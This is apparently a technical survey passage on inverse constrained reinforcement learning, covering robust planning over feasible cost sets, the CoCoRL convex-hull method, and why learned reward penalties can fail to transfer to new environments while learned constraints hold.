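$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\rho(s,a)=\tilde\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\tilde P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s,$$

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal C.$$

The equality requires the visits to each state to match the arrivals there, which ensures that some policy produces $\rho$. The last line contains one budget inequality for each feasible cost. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies problems of this form, which have finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints. One of its examples is an underwater drone whose energy use depends on salinity, temperature and currents that nobody can observe in advance. The drone's total energy use must stay within the battery's capacity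 under all possible conditions.

In the source environment with the original reward, the expert's policy stays within budget under every feasible cost. It is also optimal under each of these costs, so no policy that stays within budget under even one of them can earn more reward. Solving the optimization for a robust plan is therefore useful only when the reward or the dynamics change.

### Hard constraints

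If the budget is zero, a plan must give zero weight to every state-action pair to which at least one feasible cost function assigns a positive cost. The learner can set the entries of the occupancy measure $\rho$ to zero for all these pairs and solve an ordinary linear program for the rest.

In the two-route example, suppose the learner has kept both explanations, the rotten plank and the gas in cell $x$. The union contains the short action and every action in $x$. In the target environment, where the wall is gone, the new passage into $x$ is not in the union, but the equality in the program still rules it out. Arrivals at $x$ must match the total weight of the actions there, which is zero, so the agent can't enter $x$, and only the long route remains. The program therefore applies Scobee and Sastry's rule for empty states automatically. It also works when transitions are random, though it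 has no solution if every action at the start has some chance of leading to $x$.

How cautious the plan is depends on which feasible set the learner uses. All constraints in the minimal set forbid the same state-action pairs, so satisfying all of them is no more restrictive than satisfying one. Without the minimality requirement, the set also includes the trivial constraint, which forbids every pair the expert didn't use, so the robust plan can use only the expert's pairs. With several experts, the learner can switch between their paths where they cross, but it can't take a step that none of them took.

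### Soft constraints

Under a positive budget, a list of forbidden pairs is no longer enough. The learner can instead build up the constraints it needs one at a time:

1. Solve the linear program with only a few of the feasible cost functions.
2. Find the feasible cost function under which the resulting plan exceeds the budget by the most.
3. Stop if the excess is no more than a tolerance $\eta$. Otherwise, add this cost function to the program and repeat.

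Zhang, Peng and colleagues adapted this procedure from older work on optimization with infinitely many constraints. *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (Mehrotra and Papp, 2013) developed a related method for convex constraints.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions. Action $a$ earns 1, action $b$ earns 0.8, and a safe action earns 0.5. The learner knows that the costs of $a$ and $b$ add up to 1 but doesn't know either cost, so $a$ costs $y$ and $b$ costs $1-y$ for some $y$ between 0 and 1. The budget is 0.5.

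If the learner starts with $y=0.5$, both actions satisfy the constraint and it always takes $a$. The worst case for this plan is $y=1$, which makes its cost 1. Adding the constraint for $y=1$ limits $a$ to half the time, so the next plan takes $a$ and $b$ equally often, with an expected reward of 0.9. Its expected cost is $0.5y+0.5(1-y)=0.5$ for every $y$, so it satisfies all of the infinitely many inequalities, and the procedure stops after imposing only two of them.

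Step 2 can be difficult in general, but for a soft feasible cost set it is another linear program. For an expert who spends the whole budget, the feasibility condition was $A^r\le\lambda(Q^c-V^c)$. Dividing by the price $\lambda$ and writing $\kappa=1/\lambda$ gives

$$\kappa\,A^r(s,a)\le Q^c(s,a)-V^c(s).$$

The expert's policy is fixed, so $Q^c$ and $V^c$ are linear in $c$, and the inequality is linear in $c$ and $\kappa$ together. If costs also have an upper limit, the feasible costs (including the limiting case $\kappa=0$) form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. The worst cost for any plan is at a corner, so the procedure stops after finitely many steps. The inequality uses the dynamics of the source environment, where the expert acted, while step 1 uses the dynamics of the target environment.

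A polytope also allows the learner to avoid the repetition. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020), which concerns agents that can't observe the full state, uses a standard result from linear programming called duality. If the feasible costs are the non-negative solutions of $Gc\le g$, then $\rho$ stays within budget under all of them exactly when there are weights $w\ge 0$ with

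$$G^{\top}w\ge\rho\quad\text{and}\quad g^{\top}w\le\epsilon.$$

The learner adds the weights $w$ as variables and solves one larger linear program. Adding constraints one at a time is still useful when the set has no such description, for example when a neural network represents the costs.

When the step-by-step procedure stops, its plan earns at least as much as the true robust plan, because the learner has imposed only some of the constraints. However, the plan may exceed the budget by up to $\eta$. All earlier plans exceed the budget by more than $\eta$ under some feasible cost, so a learner that runs out of time shouldn't use its latest plan. To stay within the budget, the learner can run the procedure with a budget of $\epsilon-\eta$, provided that some plan meets this tighter limit.

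Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of cost parameters. They acknowledge that this is no better in theory than checking a fixed grid of cost functions, but they found their method far more efficient in experiments.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to policies represented by neural networks. Their algorithm adds any constraint that the current policy violates by more than $\eta$, which saves searching for the worst one. After updating the policy, it removes constraints whose Lagrange multiplier is zero, meaning that they have no influence on the solution. They prove that the number of rounds is at most

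$$K\le\frac{2L^2}{m\,\eta^2}\,(J_{\max}-J^*),$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the best reward without constraints, $J^*$ is the best with all of them, $L$ limits how quickly costs change with the policy's parameters, and $m$ measures the curvature of the problem. Halving the tolerance quadruples the limit. The proof assumes that the algorithm solves each smaller problem optimally and that each new policy stays close to the last. It also needs $m$ to be positive. A linear program over occupancy measures has no curvature, so the proof doesn't cover it, and a learner using one should keep its old constraints.

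The learner may also have to estimate the target's transition probabilities from samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) considers a learner with a simulator and $n$ known constraints. If violations of up to $\eta$ are acceptable, its algorithm needs about $nSA/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound would be useless for infinitely many constraints. Zhang, Peng and colleagues have a bound of about $S^2A^2/((1-\gamma)^3\eta^2)$, which doesn't depend on the number of constraints. They point out that the learner knows the cost functions and has to estimate only the transitions, so more constraints don't make the statistical problem harder.

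If no violation is acceptable, the bound of Buckley and colleagues rises to $n^3SA/((1-\gamma)^5\eta^2\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under all the budgets at once. A hard constraint has a budget of zero and costs can't be negative, so $\Delta = 0$ and the bound is infinite.

### One combined cost is stricter

A tempting shortcut is to give each pair the highest cost that any feasible function assigns to it. The learner then has only one inequality to check, and a plan that passes is safe under every member of the set. But the combined test is stricter than necessary:

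$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\max_{c\in\mathcal C}c(s,a).$$

The left side must use one cost function for the whole plan, while the right side can take each pair's cost from a different function, even if no single function in the set assigns all those costs.

Suppose one feasible function assigns a cost of 1 to pair $a$ and 0 to pair $b$, and another does the reverse. A plan visits each pair with weight 0.4, and the budget is 0.5. The plan's cost is 0.4 under either function, so it satisfies both constraints. Under the combined function its cost is 0.8, which exceeds the budget.

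In the three-action example, the combined function assigns one unit of cost to each of $a$ and $b$, although they have only one unit of cost between them. The agent can then take these two actions only half the time in total, so it earns 0.75 instead of 0.9.

The shortcut can even rule out every plan. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions. Each action incurs a separate cost of 1, and each cost has a budget of 0.5. Choosing between the actions with equal probability satisfies both constraints, but the combined cost is 1 whatever the agent does.

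Under a hard constraint, the two tests are equivalent. Both require the plan to avoid every state-action pair in the union described above, that is, every pair that is costly under at least one feasible cost function.

### Why soft costs need an upper bound

The expert's behavior can set a minimum for the cost of an action but no maximum. In the earlier example, the short action had to cost at least about 1.06, but a cost of 100 or a million would explain the expert's choice just as well.

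If costs can be arbitrarily large, any plan that takes the short action with positive probability has an unlimited worst-case cost, so the robust plan can never take it. The soft constraint has in effect become a hard one. With a maximum cost $C_{\max}$ and a budget $\epsilon$, an agent that makes one choice and has no other costs can take a possibly costly action with probability up to $\epsilon/C_{\max}$. For a budget of 0.5, this is 50% if the maximum is 1, 5% if it is 10, and 0.5% if it is 100.

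Yue and colleagues assume that costs lie between 0 and $C_{\max}$, which also limits the multiplier $\zeta$ to $C_{\max}$ divided by the smallest nonzero reward advantage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues assume costs between 0 and 1. The upper limit on costs has to come from outside knowledge, such as an estimate of the worst possible accident. Multiplying all the costs and the budget by the same number changes nothing, so the designer has to decide the ratio of the worst single event's cost to the budget.

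### Safe plans without known rewards

The feasible cost sets described so far require the learner to know the expert's reward. Lindner and colleagues remove this requirement with Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which starts from $k$ demonstrated policies that all obey the same constraints but may pursue different, unknown rewards. For example, the demonstrators might be drivers with different destinations and preferences. The learner also doesn't need to know the budgets or the number of constraints.

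CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $c_j(s,a)=\phi_j^{\top}f(s,a)$. The expected features of a policy are

$$f(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the policy is safe if $\phi_j^{\top}f(\pi)\le\xi_j$ for every constraint $j$, where $\xi_j$ is its budget. In a finite problem the learner can use a separate feature for each state-action pair. The expected features are then the occupancy measure, and any cost function fits the assumption.

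If several policies stay within every budget, so does any policy whose expected features are a weighted average of theirs, because the costs are linear in those features. The convex hull of the demonstrations' expected features is the set of all such averages, so any policy whose expected features lie in it is safe, even if the demonstrators were far from optimal.

No policy outside the hull has this guarantee. The separating hyperplane theorem states that a flat surface can always separate a point from a closed convex set that doesn't contain it. For a policy $\pi$ outside the hull, there must therefore be weights $\phi$ and a number $\xi$ such that

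$$\phi^{\top}f(\pi_i)\le\xi<\phi^{\top}f(\pi)\quad\text{for every demonstration }\pi_i.$$

If $\phi$ defines the cost and $\xi$ is the budget, every demonstration is safe but $\pi$ is not. This constraint is consistent with the demonstrations, so a careful learner can't accept $\pi$. The policies that are safe under every consistent linear constraint are thus exactly those in the hull. Lindner and colleagues call the hull maximal because adding any other policy would remove the safety guarantee.

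Knowing the demonstrators' rewards would not enlarge this set if several constraints can apply at once. Suppose each demonstrator is optimal among all truly safe policies. The hull is a subset of these policies and contains the demonstrator's policy, so the demonstrator is also optimal within the hull. Constraints that permit only the hull therefore explain every demonstration as well as the true constraints do. The learner needs a further assumption, such as minimality, to accept any policy outside the hull.

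The hull is more restrictive than the hard-constraint rule that lets a learner switch between experts' paths. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and one expert uses all of it in the first half of a journey while another uses all of it in the second half. An agent that follows the first expert and then the second would use 1, which is over the budget. Under a hard constraint neither expert uses any budget, so joining their paths is safe.

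A hull built from finitely many demonstrations has finitely many flat faces, and each face gives one cost function and one budget. To find a plan in the hull, CoCoRL computes these costs and budgets with the standard Quickhull algorithm and passes them to any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. To limit the number of faces, it adds demonstrations one at a time, always choosing the one farthest from the current hull, and stops when the rest are close enough. Leaving out a demonstration can only shrink the hull, so the guarantee still holds.

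### An example with two features

Suppose the features measure how much a driver speeds and tailgates, and three drivers have expected features of $(0,0)$, $(0.4,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.4)$. Their hull is a triangle, with one inequality for each side:

$$f_1+f_2\le 0.5,\qquad f_1\le 4f_2,\qquad f_2\le 4f_1.$$

| New plan | Speeding | Tailgating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | Safe, halfway between two demonstrations |
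| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | Outside the hull, because $f_1>4f_2$ |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | Outside the hull, because $f_1+f_2>0.5$ |
| D | 0.75 | 0 | Outside the hull, because $f_1+f_2>0.5$ and $f_1>4f_2$ |

CoCoRL rejects plan B, although it involves less speeding and less tailgating than the second driver's policy. This is because the inequality $f_1\le 4f_2$ allows more speeding when there is more tailgating. If we assume that neither feature can reduce the cost, the learner can also accept any plan with no more of each feature than some point in the hull, including plan B. This assumption makes no difference when the features are the state-action pairs of a finite problem, because their frequencies always add up to the same total, so no plan can lower one without raising another.

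Plan C may well be safe, but the demonstrations are not enough to determine whether it is. If the true rules limited speeding and tailgating to 0.4 each, all three drivers would have obeyed them, and plan C would satisfy them too.

Plan D is certainly unsafe under two further assumptions: each driver is optimal for a reward that is linear in the features, and that reward gives different totals to at least two of the demonstrations. The second driver's features are a weighted average of those of plan D (50%) and the other two drivers (25% each). If plan D were safe, the second driver could be optimal only if all four policies earned the same reward, which the second assumption rules out. Lindner and colleagues use this argument to construct the largest set of policies that the learner can prove unsafe. They suggest that an active version of the method could start with the undecided policies,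 which the learner can prove neither safe nor unsafe, when choosing which demonstrations to request.

### How many demonstrations the hull needs

A small hull is safe but may exclude the best policies. Lindner and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the reward of the best truly safe policy minus that of the best policy in the hull. If the true limits in the example are 0.4 each and a new task's reward is $f_1+f_2$, the best safe policy earns 0.8 and the best policy in the hull earns 0.5, so the regret is 0.3.

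With linear rewards, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal. Once a demonstration has shown the learner that corner, it has no regret on tasks for which the corner is best. Suppose the demonstrators are exactly optimal and the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as theirs. If the true safe set has at most $N$ corners, the probability of any regret is at most $\delta$ after

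$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

demonstrations. For 4 corners and a 5% chance of regret, this is 349 demonstrations. For 100 corners it is about 15,200. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features, typically in proportion to $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ constraints. A corner that is rarely optimal may remain missing, but few new tasks will need it.

A second theorem covers imperfect demonstrators, who choose any safe policy with a probability that rises with its reward. Its proof treats a probability density as a probability. When policies vary continuously, a random demonstration has zero probability of falling exactly on a corner, so the theorem can't guarantee zero regret after finitely many demonstrations. But the demonstrations can get closer and closer to the corners, which would bring the regret toward zero.

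In practice, the learner has to estimate each demonstrator's expected features from recorded trajectories. Lindner and colleagues prove a bound on how many it needs, but the proof omits a square in a standard inequality. With the square restored, and each cost between 0 and 1 per step, the requirement for staying within $\eta$ of every budget is

$$n_{\text{traj}}\ge\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\eta^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

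trajectories from each policy. For four constraints, 200 demonstrators, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 1,940.

Exact safety requires the learner to allow for errors in its estimates. It can draw a region of uncertainty around each estimate and keep only the points that would lie in the hull for all true values within those regions. With few trajectories, the regions may be so large that no points remain. If the learner has only one trajectory from each driver, it needs another assumption, such as that each of these trajectories was safe.

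### Tests in grids and with new dynamics

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells, running each test with 100 random seeds. Four constraints restricted how often the agent could visit the limited cells. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and its reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Methods that inferred a reward penalty produced unsafe policies.

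The researchers also tried a simple alternative that stored every demonstrator's policy and chose the one with the highest reward on the new task. When the dynamics were unchanged, it performed exactly as well as CoCoRL, even when the goals moved, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull and every corner is a demonstration.

The difference appeared when the dynamics changed. The demonstrators acted in a grid where 20% of moves were random, and the learner acted in one with no random moves. The stored policies became unsafe because the same choices now led to different cells, but CoCoRL stayed safe.

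The safety guarantee carries over to the target environment because its proof depends only on whether expected features stay within the budgets. The demonstrations establish that every combination of expected features in their convex hull is within budget. The learner calculates a new plan's expected features using the target's dynamics, and if they lie in the hull, the plan is safe. This requires the features, their weights in the costs, the budgets and the discount factor to stay the same.

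Removing randomness is also an easy change for this method. An agent in the new grid can visit every cell as often as a demonstrator did by choosing a random action for a fifth of its moves. Matching those visits is enough for safety because the costs depended only on the cells. The reverse change would be harder, because an agent whose moves sometimes fail can't reproduce the path of a demonstrator whose moves never fail.

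The choice of features also matters. The researchers describe the grid features as state-action frequencies, which would usually be impossible to match exactly in the new grid because the same intended actions would lead to different cells. The successful result may therefore depend on the small numerical tolerance that CoCoRL allows when the demonstrations don't span every dimension.

The target may allow no plan that falls inside the hull. Suppose traffic in the target of the two-feature example is so dense that every route involves at least 0.5 of tailgating. No point in the triangle has more than 0.4, so the program has no solution. Safer conditions can cause the same problem. If tailgating became impossible, the only point left in the triangle would be $(0,0)$, and the learner would have to reject any plan with even slight speeding.

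### Driving through an intersection

The second set of experiments used a simulated four-way intersection. The agent could speed up, slow down and choose to turn left, turn right or go straight. The true constraints limited four unwanted events. The agent could speed or drive too close to another car in up to 20% of steps, leave the road in up to 10% and collide in up to 5%. The researchers ran five random seeds in each of three settings:

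- the same tasks and traffic as in the demonstrations;
- demonstrations of left and right turns only, followed by a test that rewarded going straight;
- demonstrations among defensive drivers, followed by a test among aggressive ones.

CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high reward. Choosing among stored policies gave a higher reward in the first setting, but it failed in the second because none of those policies went straight, and it became unsafe in the third.

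The transfer to going straight succeeded only because the researchers gave the learner four of the simulator's nine features, the four unwanted events, and left out the direction the agent took. With all nine, every demonstration, and therefore every point in the hull, would have had a value of zero for going straight, so the learner would have rejected any plan to go straight. Lindner and colleagues note that using all the features would require more varied demonstrations.

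CoCoRL searched for a driving policy by sampling many controllers, ranking them first by constraint violations and then by reward, and sampling again near the best ones. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. CoCoRL then used a default controller that stops before the intersection and stays there, earning a reward of zero.

Such a failure doesn't prove that no policy reaches the hull, because the search may have missed one. Whenever the search did find one, the researchers confirmed that the policy was safe. The default controller is safe because the designers already knew that waiting at this intersection breaks none of the rules. Its safety doesn't depend on the demonstrations, and its features may lie outside the hull.

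## Transferring a constraint compared with transferring a reward penalty

A robust plan keeps the constraint separate from the reward, so the learner has to solve a constrained problem in every new environment. A simpler option is to replace the constraint with a learned penalty, called a reward correction, that is added to the reward. Any standard reinforcement learning method can then plan with the corrected reward. A reward correction can explain the expert's behavior in the source environment as well as a cost function does, but a larger reward in a target environment can outweigh the penalty.

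### The case for a penalty

Most ICRL methods solve three nested problems, which Kim and colleagues write as

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;J(\pi^E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c).$$

Here $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. The inner problem trains a policy, the middle one sets the weight $\lambda$ on the cost, and the outer one chooses the cost function. Each change to the cost function requires a new $\lambda$ and a new policy, so an error at one level affects the others.

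Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as a product. Suppose the candidate cost functions include every non-negative multiple of each candidate. Choosing $c$ and then $\lambda$ is then no more flexible than choosing $c$ alone, and one level disappears:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi}\;J(\pi^E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c).$$

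This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in which part of the reward is already known, so methods from that older field apply directly.

A network whose output must lie between 0 and 1 doesn't meet the condition, because doubling a cost could take it out of range. Hugessen and colleagues therefore allowed larger costs, which their basic version clips to between 0 and 20. Their improved version drops the clipping and penalizes squared costs on the expert's trajectories, where a safe expert should incur none. It also uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, and regularly resets the last layer of the cost predictor so it can adapt to the changing penalty.

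They tested both versions on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of a range of positions. The basic version violated the constraint in fewer episodes than an implementation of the three-level method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021). The improved version also collected more reward before the first violation. In another test, 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. The improved version and the three-level method both kept violations near zero. The improved version earned more reward on average, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%.

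These results don't isolate the effect of removing a level, because the penalty versions also used a different algorithm to train the policy. The three-level method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues tried it with that algorithm. Results also varied widely between runs. All the tests took place in the environment where the expert had acted, so they don't measure transfer.

### Which corrections explain the expert

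In *Understanding Constraint Inference*, Yue and colleagues call a reward correction $\Delta r$ feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for the reward $r+\Delta r$ without any constraint. With all values computed for the expert's policy, the conditions are

$$Q^{r+\Delta r}(s,a)=V^{r+\Delta r}(s)\ \text{ if the expert takes } a,\qquad Q^{r+\Delta r}(s,a)\le V^{r+\Delta r}(s)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

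In the two-route example, a reward correction that changes only the short action must be $-0.09$ or lower. The size of the correction therefore matters from the start, whereas any positive cost would be enough under a hard constraint.

The paper's formula for the feasible corrections simplifies to

$$r+\Delta r=-\zeta+(E-\gamma P)V,$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state, and $\zeta$ is zero for the expert's actions and zero or positive for all others. The right side doesn't contain $r$. The known reward therefore shifts the set of corrections but doesn't narrow it. One feasible correction is $\Delta r=-r$, which cancels the reward and makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. If the goal reward then doubled in the target, the corrected reward would be $2r-r=r$, and the agent would take the short route.

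The looser conditions make corrections cheaper to estimate. For a learner that samples every state-action pair equally often from a simulator, Yue and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for corrections is at most

$$n\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\eta^2}\Big).$$

The bound for costs grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, so it is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward advantages, which a learner has to estimate to decide which actions need a cost.

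Only the sample bound for costs contains the smallest reward advantage. For 392 state-action pairs, a discount factor of 0.9, a smallest advantage of 0.09 and a target accuracy of 1, the expression for costs is about 600 billion and the one for corrections is about 13 million. Both are upper limits, so their ratio doesn't prove that corrections need fewer samples, but corrections did converge faster in the experiments.

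### How a larger reward defeats a correction

Yue and colleagues illustrate the danger with two paths to a goal, one of which crosses an unsafe cell. In the source, the unsafe path has a reward of 2 and the safe path has a reward of 1, but the expert takes the safe path. A correction of $-1-\beta$ on the unsafe cell explains this choice, where $\beta$ is a small positive number (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the likelihood method). In the target, the rewards change slightly.

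| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Source reward | $2$ | $1$ |
| Source reward with the correction | $1-\beta$ | $1$ |
| Target reward | $2+\beta$ | $1-\beta$ |
| Target reward with the correction | $1$ | $1-\beta$ |

In the source, the penalty of $1+\beta$ exceeds the reward difference of 1 between the paths, so the safe path is better by $\beta$. In the target, the difference grows to $1+2\beta$, and the same penalty leaves the safe path worse by $\beta$. An agent with a hard constraint on the cell would still take the safe path, because no reward can make up for a forbidden visit.

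A numerical example uses a grid of ten cells, a discount factor of 0.7, a goal reward of 10 and a correction of $-3$ for entering the unsafe cell. At the decisive step in the source, the unsafe action is worth 1.9 and the safe one 2.401. In the target, the goal reward is 20 and moves from four of the cells are partly random, so the unsafe action is worth 6.8 and the safe one 4.046. Doubling the reward alone would have made the unsafe action better, since the safe one would then have been worth 4.802.

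The paper's general condition compares how much the corrected value of each action changes between environments. In the source, the unsafe action's corrected value must be no higher than that of the expert's action. The correction fails if moving to the target raises the unsafe action's value, relative to every alternative, by more than it fell short in the source. New rewards, new transition probabilities, or a change in what the expert would do later can cause this.

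### What a learned hard constraint guarantees

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove a safety lemma about the state-action pairs that would tempt an agent to break the constraint. In each environment, these are the pairs with a positive reward advantage over an expert who obeys the true constraint there. The overlap is

$$G=\{(s,a):A^r_{\text{source}}(s,a)>0\}\cap\{(s,a):A^r_{\text{target}}(s,a)>0\}.$$

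By the lemma, every feasible cost function learned in the source blocks every pair in $G$ in the target. The proof is that each of these pairs has a positive learned cost, because it had a positive reward advantage in the source. Any policy that might visit one therefore has a positive expected cost, which exceeds a budget of zero.

The lemma applies only to the overlap. A state-action pair can be dangerous and have a positive reward advantage in the target even though the expert had no reason to use it in the source. The minimal feasible cost set then assigns it no cost. In the two-route example, this happens with the action that bumped into a wall. Its reward advantage was $0.9\times0.81-0.81=-0.081$ in the source and becomes 0.09 once the wall is gone. The agent then takes the action even if cell $x$ contains gas, and the lemma still holds because this pair was never in $G$.

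The learner also can't compute the overlap in advance, because the target's list depends on what a safe expert would do there, which depends on the constraint the learner is trying to infer. Yue and colleagues assume that the overlap isn't empty. They analyse the reward lost under changed dynamics in a separate theorem with further assumptions.

### Soft constraints

With a positive budget, the size of a cost matters, so a change in the environment can offset the cost much as it can offset a reward correction. Discounting alone can do this. For example, with a discount factor of 0.7 and a budget of 0.015, a single visit with cost 1 stays within the budget if it happens at step 12 or later, because $0.7^{12}\approx0.014$.

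Yue and colleagues give an example in which entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (both figures omit a shared discount). A learned cost of 0.85 exceeds the budget, so it rules out the path through the cell. In the target, the same move reaches the cell only 90% of the time. The learned expected cost falls to 0.765, which is within budget, but the true expected cost is 0.9, so the agent breaks the constraint. The example assumes that the agent must commit to one path. If it could choose at random, it could take the unsafe path 80% of the time in the source even under the true cost.

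A soft cost function still has one advantage over a correction, because changing the reward doesn't change the expected cost of any policy. Yue and colleagues raised the goal reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 in one of their grids, with a budget of 0.015. The learned correction led to safe policies up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe ones from 1.6, while the learned cost function led to safe policies at every reward tested.

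Soft costs also provably keep the guarantee for the overlap if the dynamics stay the same and every policy that was optimal in the source is still optimal in the target. But under those conditions the learner could simply reuse the expert's policy.

### Experiments with a new target

The main experiments used the four seven-by-seven gridworlds with hard constraints. In the source, 5% of moves were random and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. In the target, 10% of moves were random and the goal rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four grids. The goal and the constrained cells were in the same positions in both. Both methods sampled all state-action pairs equally, and the experiments used three random seeds.

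In the source environment, policies using reward corrections reached their final reward and cost sooner than those using learned cost functions. In the target environment, policies using the reward corrections had positive costs, while those using the learned cost functions converged to zero cost and the expert's reward.

The experiment is a harder test for reward corrections than for costs. A goal reward of 15 can easily outweigh a penalty learned for a reward of 1, but scaling all the rewards doesn't change which state-action pairs are forbidden. Only the extra randomness could change that. Moving the goal would have tested whether the learned costs also protect the agent when new pairs lead to high reward.

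Yue and colleagues also tested a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay out of a region behind it. The target environment raised all rewards by only 10% and added random noise to the robot's observations. The reward correction, learned with the approach of Hugessen and colleagues, eliminated violations sooner than the learned cost function did in the source environment. But it failed to prevent them in the target, and the cost function transferred better.

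### When no penalty can replace the constraint

In the examples so far, a larger penalty would have kept the agent safe. Lindner and colleagues, who developed CoCoRL, prove two propositions about cases where no penalty can keep the agent safe. Both proofs use their example of two actions with separate costs and budgets, where the only safe policy chooses each action half the time.

The first proposition concerns a reward inferred from one expert. For the even mix to be optimal, the inferred reward must be the same for both actions. But then always choosing one action is also optimal, even though it breaks a constraint. Every reward that explains the expert therefore has an unsafe optimal policy. A method that favours randomness would still pick the even mix here, so the proposition shows only that safety isn't guaranteed.

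The other proposition concerns a penalty shared between two tasks with known rewards. Suppose the first task pays 1 for either action, while the second pays 0 for action $a_1$ and 1 for action $a_2$. The expert has to choose evenly in both tasks. A shared correction $\Delta r$ would have to satisfy

$$1+\Delta r(a_1)=1+\Delta r(a_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+\Delta r(a_1)=1+\Delta r(a_2).$$

The first equation requires the two corrections to be equal, and the second requires them to differ by 1, so no shared correction exists. The two cost functions and their budgets do explain both tasks.

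Lindner and colleagues also tested penalties on their grids and in the driving simulator. One comparison method was given the demonstrators' rewards and had to learn only the shared penalty, but its policies were still unsafe. In the simulator, agents trained with penalties usually avoided crashes, since crashing also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the reward changed, which the researchers suggest happened because the penalty was no longer the right size.

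### Would a very large penalty be enough?

Both propositions depend on positive budgets. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough penalty does work for a hard constraint. The agent must never enter the failure set, which consists of the states that already violate the true constraint. When the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every policy that is optimal for the penalized reward is safe and earns as much as the best safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory.

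In the two-route example, the short action has a reward advantage of $0.09R$, where $R$ is the goal reward. A penalty of 0.1 deters the agent only until $R$ reaches 1.11, and a penalty of 10 only until $R$ reaches 111. More generally, suppose that moves are deterministic, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and the agent always has a safe alternative to a forbidden action. Then any immediate penalty above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is enough to deter the forbidden action, because the agent can't gain more discounted reward than that by taking it.

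The penalty must be larger if it arrives late. A car may be certain to crash long before it hits anything, and discounting shrinks the delayed penalty. Massiani and colleagues' threshold therefore contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the longest possible time between when failure becomes unavoidable and when it happens. For a discount factor of 0.7 and a delay of 20 steps, this factor is about 1,250.

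The learner also has to know where to put the large penalty. The conditions for a feasible correction allow a penalty on any action the expert doesn't take, but penalizing all of them would only force the agent to copy the expert. To penalize just the actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's, the learner has to estimate the sign of each reward advantage. Costs take more samples to learn because they require this same step, so a correction that is safe to enlarge loses much of its sample efficiency. Outside the overlap, it also offers no more protection than a hard constraint.

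When actions have random outcomes, an agent facing a fixed penalty, however large, will still take a risk that is small enough relative to the gain. With a penalty of 10, for example, it would accept a 1% chance of a forbidden visit for any gain above 0.1. A constraint with a budget of zero rules out any chance of a forbidden visit.

Under a soft constraint, which allows violations within a budget, no fixed penalty may single out the right policy. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent whose best policy within budget takes a risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10 the agent always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does, which is too cautious. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so always taking the action scores as well as taking it 10% of the time.

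Large penalties also make training harder. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, although they cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed dedicated constrained algorithms. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large coefficients can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative, and that smooth penalties, such as the squared excess cost, usually become exactly equivalent to the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

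### Learning a penalty but transferring a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues propose inferring the function as a penalty in the source and then imposing it as a constraint in the target, with a new multiplier $\lambda$. They argue that this loses nothing, because the function equals the one a three-level method would learn, up to a constant factor. Yue and colleagues' experiments don't test this proposal, because they added the correction to the target's reward. Their results are evidence against transferring a penalty, but a learner could still use one to infer the constraint.

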